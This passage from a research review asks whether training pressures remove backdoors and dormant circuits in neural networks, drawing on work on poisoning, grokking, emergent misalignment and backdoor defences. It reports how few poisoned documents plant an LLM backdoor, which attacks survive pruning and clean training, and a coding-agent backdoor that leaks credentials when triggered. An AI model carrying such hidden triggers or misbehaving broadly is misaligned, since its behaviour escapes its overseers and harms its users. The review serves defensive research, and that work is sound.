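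In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting in further training to this effect. They froze the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, most of which belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new data. This reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five settings without reducing what the models learned. In one model, turning off weight decay made almost no difference.

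Apart from weight decay, a token's input weights change only when the token appears in the training data. So if a backdoor responds to a rare trigger word with a rare phrase, clean training doesn't change how the model recognises the trigger, but it keeps lowering the scores for the phrase. It would lower them much less if the backdoor responded in common words. In models that use one table of weights for both input and output, the trigger word's weights would change too.

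### Why simple functions are easy to find

A subtler pressure towards simplicity comes from the number of weight settings that produce each function. If a network's weights are set at random, some functions turn up far more often than others. Valle-Pérez, Louis and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the common ones are simple. The procedure that turns weights into a function is short: read the weights, put them into the network and run it on every input. The complexity of a complicated function therefore has to come from the weights, many of which must take particular values, while a simple function leaves more of them free.

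According to the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks work on new data partly because, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up more volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a test using Guess & Check, which draws random weights until a network happens to fit. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised much like those trained by gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that gradient descent has an advantage over random sampling, but that the advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

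Singular learning theory measures this room with the *learning coefficient*, λ. As the permitted error ε gets smaller, the share of weight settings with error below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a solution with a low λ has a lot of room. The table shows three cases with two weights, each between −1 and 1, and a permitted error of 0.0001.

| Error | λ | Share of settings within the limit | Bits to specify them |
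|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (both weights matter) | 1 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| w₁² (w₂ is idle) | ½ | 1% | 6.6 |
| (w₁ × w₂)² (either can be near zero) | ½ | 5.6% | 4.2 |

The last column is log₂ of one divided by the share. Urdshals and colleagues use this as the length of the model's description in their two-part code, and this links volume to MDL. With n training examples, the leading term of that length is λ × log n. They also tested the link on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to be harder to compress, and when they compressed models by rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training.

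Both weights matter in the first case. The counting argument favours the second because w₂ can take any value there, so it doesn't favour setting w₂ to 0 over leaving it at 0.9. If w₂ acts only when a yellow square appears, the clean network and the backdoored one both lie within the same 1% of settings. This code describes only behaviour on the data, so it gives both networks the same 6.6 bits. The earlier example counted 1,000 bits for the backdoor because the description there had to spell it out.

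A particular backdoor is unlikely to arise by chance, because few settings of the weights produce it. If it needs 20 idle weights, each within a certain tenth of its range, random settings will produce it once in 10²⁰ tries on average. A planted backdoor would also soon disappear if training kept drawing new settings at random from those that fit the data. But gradient descent doesn't change idle weights at random, so a network that starts with the backdoor keeps it.

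GP has the same bias. Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa (2024), in *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, studied programs that are lists of instructions and found that behaviours become exponentially rarer as they get more complex. They attribute this to the number of ways to arrange neutral code, which is similar to Huang and colleagues' explanation for concise solutions. In a simplified example, each program has 20 instructions, chosen from 100 possible ones, of which 40 do nothing. A particular sequence of three active instructions fits into about 118 times as many programs as a particular sequence of five. The shorter sequence also leaves 17 places for idle code instead of 15, so a bias towards simple behaviour can go with more unused code.

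*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that "poisoned" solutions, which fit the training data but generalise extremely badly, occupy much less volume than ordinary ones. A backdoored network generalises well on ordinary inputs, so this result doesn't show that training avoids backdoors.

### Spare capacity

Limiting what a network can represent could rule out a backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the *memorization capacity* of a learning problem as the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a model could label arbitrarily while still answering correctly on ordinary data. They count this capacity over the inputs that the available triggers can produce, and prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data if the capacity is at least one, but not if it is zero. The proof assumes that the learner minimises its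 error on the training set.

A classifier with two weights shows how an attacker can use an idle weight. It adds w₁ × x₁ and w₂ × x₂ and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. In the clean data, x₁ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", while x₂ is always 0, so w₂ has no effect. The attacker takes "no" examples, sets x₂ to 1 as the trigger and relabels them "yes". With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the classifier gets every clean example right and answers "yes" whenever the trigger is present. More generally, if the inputs have d coordinates but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has room for at least d − s such triggers.

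Spare capacity can exist even when ordinary data cover every possible input. Suppose the right answer switches once between 0 and 1, and the learner can use functions with up to five switches. The four spare switches allow at least two exceptions, each using one switch to leave the right answer and another to return to it. An exception can be as narrow as a single point, which a random test would practically never hit.

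The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success depends on how rich the class of models is and how reliable the backdoor has to be. As in the MDL example, it does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can shrink toward zero as clean data is added.

Limiting the size of the weights helps in some cases. Suppose the two-weight classifier must give each correct answer a score of at least 1, and √(w₁² + w₂²) may not exceed 1. The clean data then force w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the unused weight is set to zero. Also fitting the poisoned examples would require w₂ = 2 and a total size of about 2.24, so no permitted classifier fits all the data. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and triggers no larger than the margin, the distance between the ordinary examples and the boundary separating the two answers. In such cases, the learner's failure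 to fit the data reveals the poisoning.

A stronger trigger weakens this protection. If the attacker sets x₂ to 10, w₂ only needs to be 0.2 and the total size only 1.02, so a limit with a little slack would allow the backdoor. The protection also requires the clean task to use nearly all the capacity that the limit allows, and nobody knows how to set such a limit for a large language model without losing useful abilities.

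### When the trigger is the simplest feature

A trigger is often much simpler than the task itself. Recognising a yellow square is easier than reading a road sign, so a bias towards simple features can help an attacker.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, show how strong this bias can be. They built data in which either of two features perfectly predicts the label. A single cut-off on the first feature separates the two labels, while the second feature requires two cut-offs because one label lies in the middle and the other at both ends. They proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, learns to rely almost entirely on the first feature and barely changes its weights for the second. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a broader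 class of data, with any number of complex features, for infinitely wide networks.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in larger networks. Each image in one dataset combined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, with a photograph of a car or a truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their answers. Yet a network could identify the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only clue. In another dataset, the simple feature was only 95% reliable and the complex ones were perfect, but the networks still relied on the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. Dropout and a penalty on large weights did not remove this bias toward simple features.

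These results do not apply directly to a typical backdoor, because the simple feature was present in every example, whereas a trigger appears in only a few and the network still has to learn the ordinary task for the rest. The results do make it plausible that, as in the MDL example, a network would learn one rule about the trigger rather than memorise each poisoned example.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates the trigger strength α needed for a given share π of poisoned data. It compares a linear classifier, which represents a network whose internal features stay fixed, with a model that can also learn a feature for the trigger.

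- In the linear classifier, poisoning tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π × α. A triggered input is shifted by α in the same direction, so the total push towards the wrong answer is proportional to π × α².
- The other model also has a term that squares the input's value along the trigger direction. Poisoning gives that term a weight proportional to π × α², and squaring a triggered input contributes another α², so the push grows as π × α⁴.

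If the poisoned share falls, α has to rise enough to keep the push the same.

| Poisoned share, relative to the start | Trigger strength, fixed features | Trigger strength, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 | 10 |

With feature learning, an attacker using 100 times less poison needs a trigger only about three times as strong, compared with ten times as strong without feature learning. When the share of poison is small, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes with or without feature learning. Seddik and Seddik suggest that the smaller increase in trigger strength could help explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data.

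The exact results assume data with a bell-shaped distribution and a learned feature that points exactly along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature as well, it reached 60% to 95% of that alignment. They also trained ordinary networks on synthetic data and three image datasets. The networks that learned features needed weaker triggers at every proportion of poisoned data the researchers tried.

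Their model also suggests how such a backdoor could disappear. Without poisoned data, the best weight for the squared term is exactly zero. Ordinary inputs vary a little along the trigger direction, so a leftover detector causes small errors on them, and gradient descent on clean data would shrink its weight to zero. Because the detector is not fully dormant, it would disappear even without simplicity pressure. Gradient descent on clean data would not remove a detector with a threshold that ordinary inputs never reach.

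### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some cases, no practical test can tell whether simplicity pressure has removed a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies simple networks built on a layer of random features. It proves that an attacker who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to every weight and all the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as much of cryptography does.

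Suppose a test for whether a backdoor has been removed passes nearly all clean networks. If it failed backdoored networks noticeably more often, it could be used to detect them, which the proof rules out. The test must therefore also pass nearly all backdoored networks, including those nobody has tried to clean, so passing it is no evidence that the removal worked.

The same reasoning applies to measures of simplicity. If weight size, compressed length or any other efficiently computable quantity tended to differ between the clean and the backdoored networks, it could be used to detect the backdoor. A penalty based on such a quantity therefore can't systematically favour the clean networks.

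Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can still test whether training removes it. The proof also does not show whether this kind of backdoor can survive further gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues separately show that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent cannot change, whatever the loss. The owner of such a network would probably notice that it learned nothing from further training. Weight decay acts on the weights directly, so this result does not cover it.

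An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model can learn the trigger rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled triggered and ordinary inputs can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender first needs examples of the trigger, and reconstructing the rule does not by itself remove the behaviour.

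A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly on most inputs but may give a wrong answer for a few secret pairs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this several times with different values of u and takes the most common answer. The program almost never receives the pair x and y itself, so a backdoor triggered by that pair is very unlikely to activate.

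Similar guarantees have been proved for machine learning when the true answers are close to a function with a known structure, such as a linear function or polynomial. These guarantees follow from the procedure and what is known about the true answers, so they don't depend on testing the network. No comparable proof exists for weight decay or the other simplicity pressures in large networks.

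## Experiments in which training removes a circuit by itself

Training sometimes removes a working circuit that nobody has targeted for removal. The best-studied case is *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training. Researchers have analysed the internals of such networks and tracked one circuit replacing another.

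### From memorising to calculating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, the same type of network as today's language models but far smaller. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each step used all the training pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With these settings, a weight with no gradient halves about every 690 steps, compared with 23,000 steps at settings more typical of language models.

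A network can memorise the training pairs, which doesn't help it with other pairs, or it can learn to add. The finished network turned the two numbers, a and b, into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combined the angles to give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network added up the scores from five frequencies, which all peak together only at the correct answer.

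Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure the two circuits separately. They deleted those frequencies from the outputs to see how well the network did by memorising alone, and kept only those frequencies to see how far the adding circuit had developed.

| Phase | Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
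| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The adding circuit grew and gradually replaced memorised answers, but results on new pairs stayed poor |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorising circuit faded and the network began to get new pairs right |

The sudden improvement on new pairs therefore came after the adding circuit had formed, while the network was removing the old one. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay caused the removal. Over those last 4,600 steps, decay alone would shrink an unsupported weight to 1% of its size. The clean-up was incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the output components that the adding circuit uses, the already tiny loss fell by 70%.

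### Output per unit of weight

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a reason why the general circuit replaces the memorising one, even though the memorising circuit already answers every training pair correctly. A network turns raw scores into probabilities. Larger scores make correct answers more confident and lower the loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

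Memorising becomes less efficient as there is more to memorise. Suppose each memorised pair increases the sum of squared weights by 1, while a circuit that does addition increases it by 1,000 however many pairs there are. Memorising then increases the sum by less than the circuit does if there are fewer than 1,000 pairs, and by more if there are more than 1,000. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the *critical dataset size*. It resembles the point in the earlier description-length example at which one rule about yellow squares became shorter than a list of corrections.

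They checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all the output came from the adding circuit. Memorising needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but adding did not.

The theory also predicted *ungrokking*, an effect nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it answered every one correctly, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory requires, because stronger decay penalises both circuits more.

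Ungrokking is relevant to hidden parts because the simplicity pressure removed the circuit that generalises, which people would want to keep. Weight decay favours the circuit that fits the current training examples with the smallest weights, and on a small dataset that can be one that memorises the answers.

The less efficient circuit does not always disappear. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, which suggests that both circuits survived. Varma and colleagues prove that in a simplified model the less efficient circuit can vanish or only shrink, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights.

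A small calculation shows the difference. Two circuits must together supply an output of 1, and memorising costs four times as much as adding.

- If output grows in proportion to the weights, the cost is g² + 4m², where g comes from adding and m from memorising. The cheapest split is g = 0.8 and m = 0.2, so a fifth of the output still comes from memory.
- If output is the product of two layers of weights, the cost is proportional to g + 4m. The cheapest choice is then m = 0.

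### What later experiments changed

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents both accounts. Newer experiments confirm that weight decay strongly affects grokking. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication at once.

| Weight decay | Steps until the network grokked addition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 |
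| 0.3 | 28,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 |
| 0 | Never |

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a formula for the wait between memorising and generalising. The wait is proportional to

log(N₁/N₂) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where N₁ is the sum of squared weights in the memorising network and N₂ is the sum after grokking. (With AdamW the weights can contract faster than this.) The table roughly agrees: from 0.5 down to 0.1, multiplying the decay by the number of steps always gives between 8,000 and 10,000. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) adds causal evidence. Holding the weight norm artificially high during training delayed grokking.

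Too much weight decay prevents learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of 12,000 weights to add numbers modulo 10. The network grokked in 27% of runs at a decay of 0.01, in 90% at 0.1 and in none at 1.0. The best value also varies widely between setups. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer trained with AdamW needed 5,000 times as much decay as a simpler network trained with SGD. The effect of a decay value in one network is therefore weak evidence of its effect in another.

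Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but the 12,000-weight network grokked without any in 20% of runs. Varma and colleagues already knew of such cases and called their own explanation of grokking incomplete. They suspected that gradient descent adds to the effect of weight decay because it also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly.

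*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes a different role for weight decay, which is to keep rounding from stopping learning. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights, which makes the same answers more confident. In the common 32-bit number format, once the combined probability of the wrong answers falls below about one in 17 million, the right answer's probability rounds to 1, its loss rounds to 0, and learning stalls. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. If this is its main role, a network that fails to grok without weight decay may simply have stopped learning, so its failure is poor evidence that no other simplicity pressure exists.

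Weight decay may still be needed to keep the general solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalised without weight decay, then lost that ability with further training. An otherwise identical run with a weight decay of 0.01 kept its peak performance.

Something similar to grokking has also appeared in a large language model. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and testing it on presidents left out of the training data. In some runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss. Other runs that differed only in their random seed never made the jump. This change in behaviour doesn't show whether the model removed an old circuit or just built a new one.

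### Why a dormant part is a different case

The memorising circuit was active on the training data, and a more efficient circuit could give the same answers. As the adding circuit came to produce those answers, the gradients that had maintained the memorising weights faded, and weight decay could shrink those weights. A dormant part, by contrast, produces nothing on the training inputs, so it has no output for another circuit to replace. If it has its own weights, weight decay is the only one of these pressures that acts on it, and no gradient opposes the decay.

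*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) comes closer to measuring idle weight directly. It estimates the size of the component of the weights that could change slightly without altering the outputs on the training examples. In networks trained with Adam and no weight decay, this component measured 36.0 after 300 passes through the data and 37.3 after 750, and none of the five runs generalised. With a small weight decay of 0.0001, it measured 31.3 after 300 passes, and the networks grokked. But no single threshold separated runs that generalised from runs that didn't across different learning rules. The measure also doesn't separate inert directions from dormant ones.

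A covert part resembles the memorising circuit more closely, because it is active in training and another design might do the same work. Grokking shows that training can replace such a circuit, but only if the replacement has a lower simplicity penalty and training finds it. These experiments do not establish that an honest design has a lower penalty than a covert one.

### Features that never grow

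Some networks end up simple because most of their units never become important. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) study networks with one hidden layer that start with very small weights and train without weight decay. They prove that only a few groups of units become important early in training. The units in each group respond to nearly the same feature, and the number of these features depends on the data, not on the size of the network.

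This happens because small weights grow exponentially, at a rate set by how useful their feature is. Suppose the weights of two units start at one millionth, and the second unit's weights grow at 70% of the first's rate. When the first unit's weights reach 1, the second's have reached only 0.016. A unit's effect on the output depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so if both grow this way, the second unit contributes only 0.00025.

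This prevents structure from forming rather than removing it. The later stages of training look more like forgetting. For data in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the network's reliance on a few features grows stronger as the loss approaches zero. The proof assumes that a four-unit network converges in a certain way, which they checked by experiment. Their experiments on paired digit-and-photograph images, like those of Shah and colleagues, also supported their prediction that features from the middle of training are more useful for new tasks than those left at the end. These results don't apply to a large dormant circuit that is already in place, because the argument assumes that training starts from small weights.

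### Collapse caused by gradient noise

Random variation between batches can remove units that have already grown. If all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, SGD leaves them at zero. If two units in the same layer have identical weights, SGD keeps them identical. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show that this noise can pull a network into these states even when reducing the training loss would move it away from them.

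Near zero, the noise in a weight's updates is proportional to the weight, so it acts like random multiplication. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor, 1.05, is above 1 because the loss favours a larger weight. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.8, so after 100 steps a typical weight has shrunk to about 0.001% of its original size. For a network with a single unit, Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs when the learning rate and the noise are large compared with the strength of the pattern the unit could learn.

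Two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, had layers with large clusters of nearly identical units after training. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, but changing the batch size had no such simple effect. Continuing at a high learning rate long after accuracy had levelled off reduced the number further, and accuracy ended up higher once the rate was lowered.

The pressure from gradient noise can remove a circuit even if it slightly improves the training score, so it might remove a hidden part that contributes very little. Using size only to choose between programs with equal scores would never do this. However, making two units identical removes no function and may leave a backup. A dormant circuit with its own weights is unaffected, because it gets no gradient and therefore no noise.

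### Description length against weight penalties

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with networks that already solved their tasks perfectly and tested how each penalty affected them. The tasks used small artificial languages, such as strings with equal numbers of a's and b's or correctly matched brackets, and the network predicted the probability of each next symbol.

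The experiments compared MDL with the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty, which adds up their squares. The MDL code counts the bits needed to list the network's units and connections and to write each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.02234 takes more bits than a weight of 0.1, even though it is smaller, because it is written as 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10.

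MDL has no usable gradient, so the main experiment used evolution, with mutation but no crossover. The initial population included one copy of the perfect network. The table gives the description length, in bits, of that network and of the network selected under each penalty.

| Task | Perfect network | MDL | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 460 | 600 |
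| Two kinds of matched brackets | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2,248 |
| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | 1,200 |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 1,215 | 1,330 |

MDL left the compact network unchanged and shrank the larger ones by more than 40%, with test scores within about 2% of the theoretical best. Under L1 and L2, evolution replaced the perfect networks with bigger ones that fitted accidental patterns in the training sample. Test scores on these four tasks under L2 were 1% to 21% worse than the best possible. Penalising large weights was therefore not enough to prevent unnecessary structure.

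The English fragment also shows the danger of MDL. The compressed network fitted the training sentences slightly better than the perfect one, but it gave a probability of zero to a correct next word in the test set. The search had apparently lost something needed for rare sentences but not for the training sentences. Like the deletion procedure that could discard the leap-year exception, the search could not distinguish such a part from an unwanted one.

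Abudy and colleagues also trained the perfect networks for three tasks by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty. The test score got worse in every case, though often by less than 1%. They used one penalty strength and one random seed, and could not include MDL. These penalties failed to preserve a perfect solution in these runs, but the experiment doesn't show what gradient descent would do if it could minimise description length.

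### Misbehaviour in one domain or in all of them

Researchers have studied a related question in large language models through experiments on *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers, such as advice to break the law, to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none.

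A model that writes bad code but otherwise behaves well would fit the same training data. It might require larger changes to the weights, because it needs a condition that limits the bad behaviour to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow form with general misalignment in 2026 and found the general form much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Circuit efficiency would predict this result if a change that applies everywhere requires smaller changes to the weights than one that applies only in some places.

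In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have ended up at much the same solution.

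If the general form of a bad behaviour is simpler than the narrow form, simplicity pressure makes the behaviour less hidden by spreading it to situations where people can notice it. But this happens only if misbehaving in those situations does not raise the training loss. That was the case with the insecure-code data, which contained no examples of good behaviour outside programming. When the data include examples of good behaviour without a trigger, making the bad behaviour depend on the trigger lowers the loss enough to justify the added complexity. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message.

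Other results cast doubt on the idea that training finds a single, general "be bad" solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The further a question was from the data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Training data written as code produced, on average, about half as many misaligned answers as data with the same content written as requests for advice.

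Li and colleagues also compared the internal changes that different datasets produced. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice shifted the internal activity in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The shifts from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. So the behaviour spreads beyond its original domain, but unevenly, and different training data can produce it through different internal changes.

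It is also unclear how completely further training removes the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples initially seemed to erase it almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

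## Experiments on planted backdoors

The memorising circuit in the grokking experiments was active on the training data, so its removal is weak evidence that simplicity pressure removes dormant parts. A planted backdoor is a more direct test, because the researchers know its trigger.

Experiments on planted backdoors usually report two figures. *Trigger success* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, and *clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right. Low trigger success does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because a network can stop showing a behaviour while keeping most of the weights that produced it. If brief retraining on harmless data brings the behaviour back, the treatment only suppressed it.

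### How little poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish, through the training text. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

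The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. This fits the earlier description-length calculation, in which the number of poisoned examples needed to justify a backdoor does not depend on the amount of clean data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They used symbolic regression to find a formula for how often the trigger worked. According to that formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

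The poisoning did little harm to other abilities. In a separate experiment, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. It scored within one percentage point of the original model on eight standard tests.

Earlier work showed signs of this pattern. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that trigger success stayed almost constant when the researchers shrank a dataset of three million examples, and that larger models were easier to poison.

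### Pruning units that ordinary inputs leave idle

Liu and colleagues proposed *fine-pruning* in 2018. It runs clean inputs through a network, deletes the units that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Like Helmuth and colleagues' simplification of finished programs, it deletes parts that seem not to matter on the available examples.

The method assumes that a backdoor has its own units and that ordinary inputs rarely activate them. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of many attacks and defences, partly supports this. The sets of units that clean and triggered inputs activated tended to overlap less in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and the overlap was smaller when the attack was more effective.

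Later attacks often survive fine-pruning. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The defender had 5% of the clean training data. These are three of their results:

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Trigger success before | Clean accuracy after | Trigger success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
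| BadNet (a small visible patch) | 92.6% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 1.2% |
| Blended (a faint pattern over the whole image) | 93.7% | 99.6% | 92.7% | 49.5% |
| SAPA (an attack from 2024) | 94.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% | 92.2% |

Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful if the trigger's success rate falls below 15%. By that standard, fine-pruning succeeded in 4 of their 16 main settings on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean inputs barely fell, so the pruned units were mostly unnecessary for normal classification, but in most cases the backdoor did not depend on them either.

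One reason is that backdoors share units with normal behaviour. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) describes training backdoored networks to do badly on clean inputs. The units whose weights changed most during this training also tended to be crucial to the backdoor. Fine-pruning would keep such units because ordinary inputs activate them.

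The amount of sharing may depend on when the network learns the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two image classifiers trained on the same kind of poisoned data. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the internal representation of the classifier that had already learned from clean images, but were thoroughly mixed with the clean images in the one trained from scratch.

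Some backdoors are easier to separate from the rest of the model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and found that the weight changes that carried the backdoor were separable from those that carried ordinary knowledge. Subtracting the backdoor's changes removed it while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high. This works best if the defender knows the trigger. Otherwise the defender first has to reconstruct it.

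### Continued training on clean data

Gradient descent on clean data should not change a fully dormant circuit that has its own weights. In practice, clean training usually weakens backdoors, which suggests that they share weights with ordinary behaviour or are not fully dormant.

Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Trigger success fell slowly. In one run, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so steps 100 to 1,000 lowered it about as much as steps 10 to 100. Backdoors that all started with near 100% trigger success faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

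Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch language too. This soon became rare during clean training, while the real trigger kept much of its effect.

In the Llama fine-tuning experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples brought trigger success close to zero. Weight decay is unlikely to be the main reason. The learning rate was 0.00005, and Souly and colleagues report that the run lasted 32,000 steps. Even with a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient updates would have kept 85% of its value, so gradient updates probably overwrote the backdoor.

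Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested a backdoor in coding agents, language models that edit and run software. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send private credentials to an outsider. Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 steps on clean examples and trained them for 150 steps with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The last column gives the share of tasks solved at the three stages on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems.

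| Model size | Trigger success after planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Tasks solved at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7%, 6.7%, 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3%, 6.7%, 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7%, 5.3%, 4.7% |

Each trigger success rate is based on 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one answer. Most of the drop in trigger success happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed the remaining rate little. In another test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the largest model's trigger success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. None of the 100 matching clean inputs activated the backdoor at any point in that stage.

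The largest model is a poor example of a backdoor with no side effects. Before planting, it solved 33.7% of the tasks.

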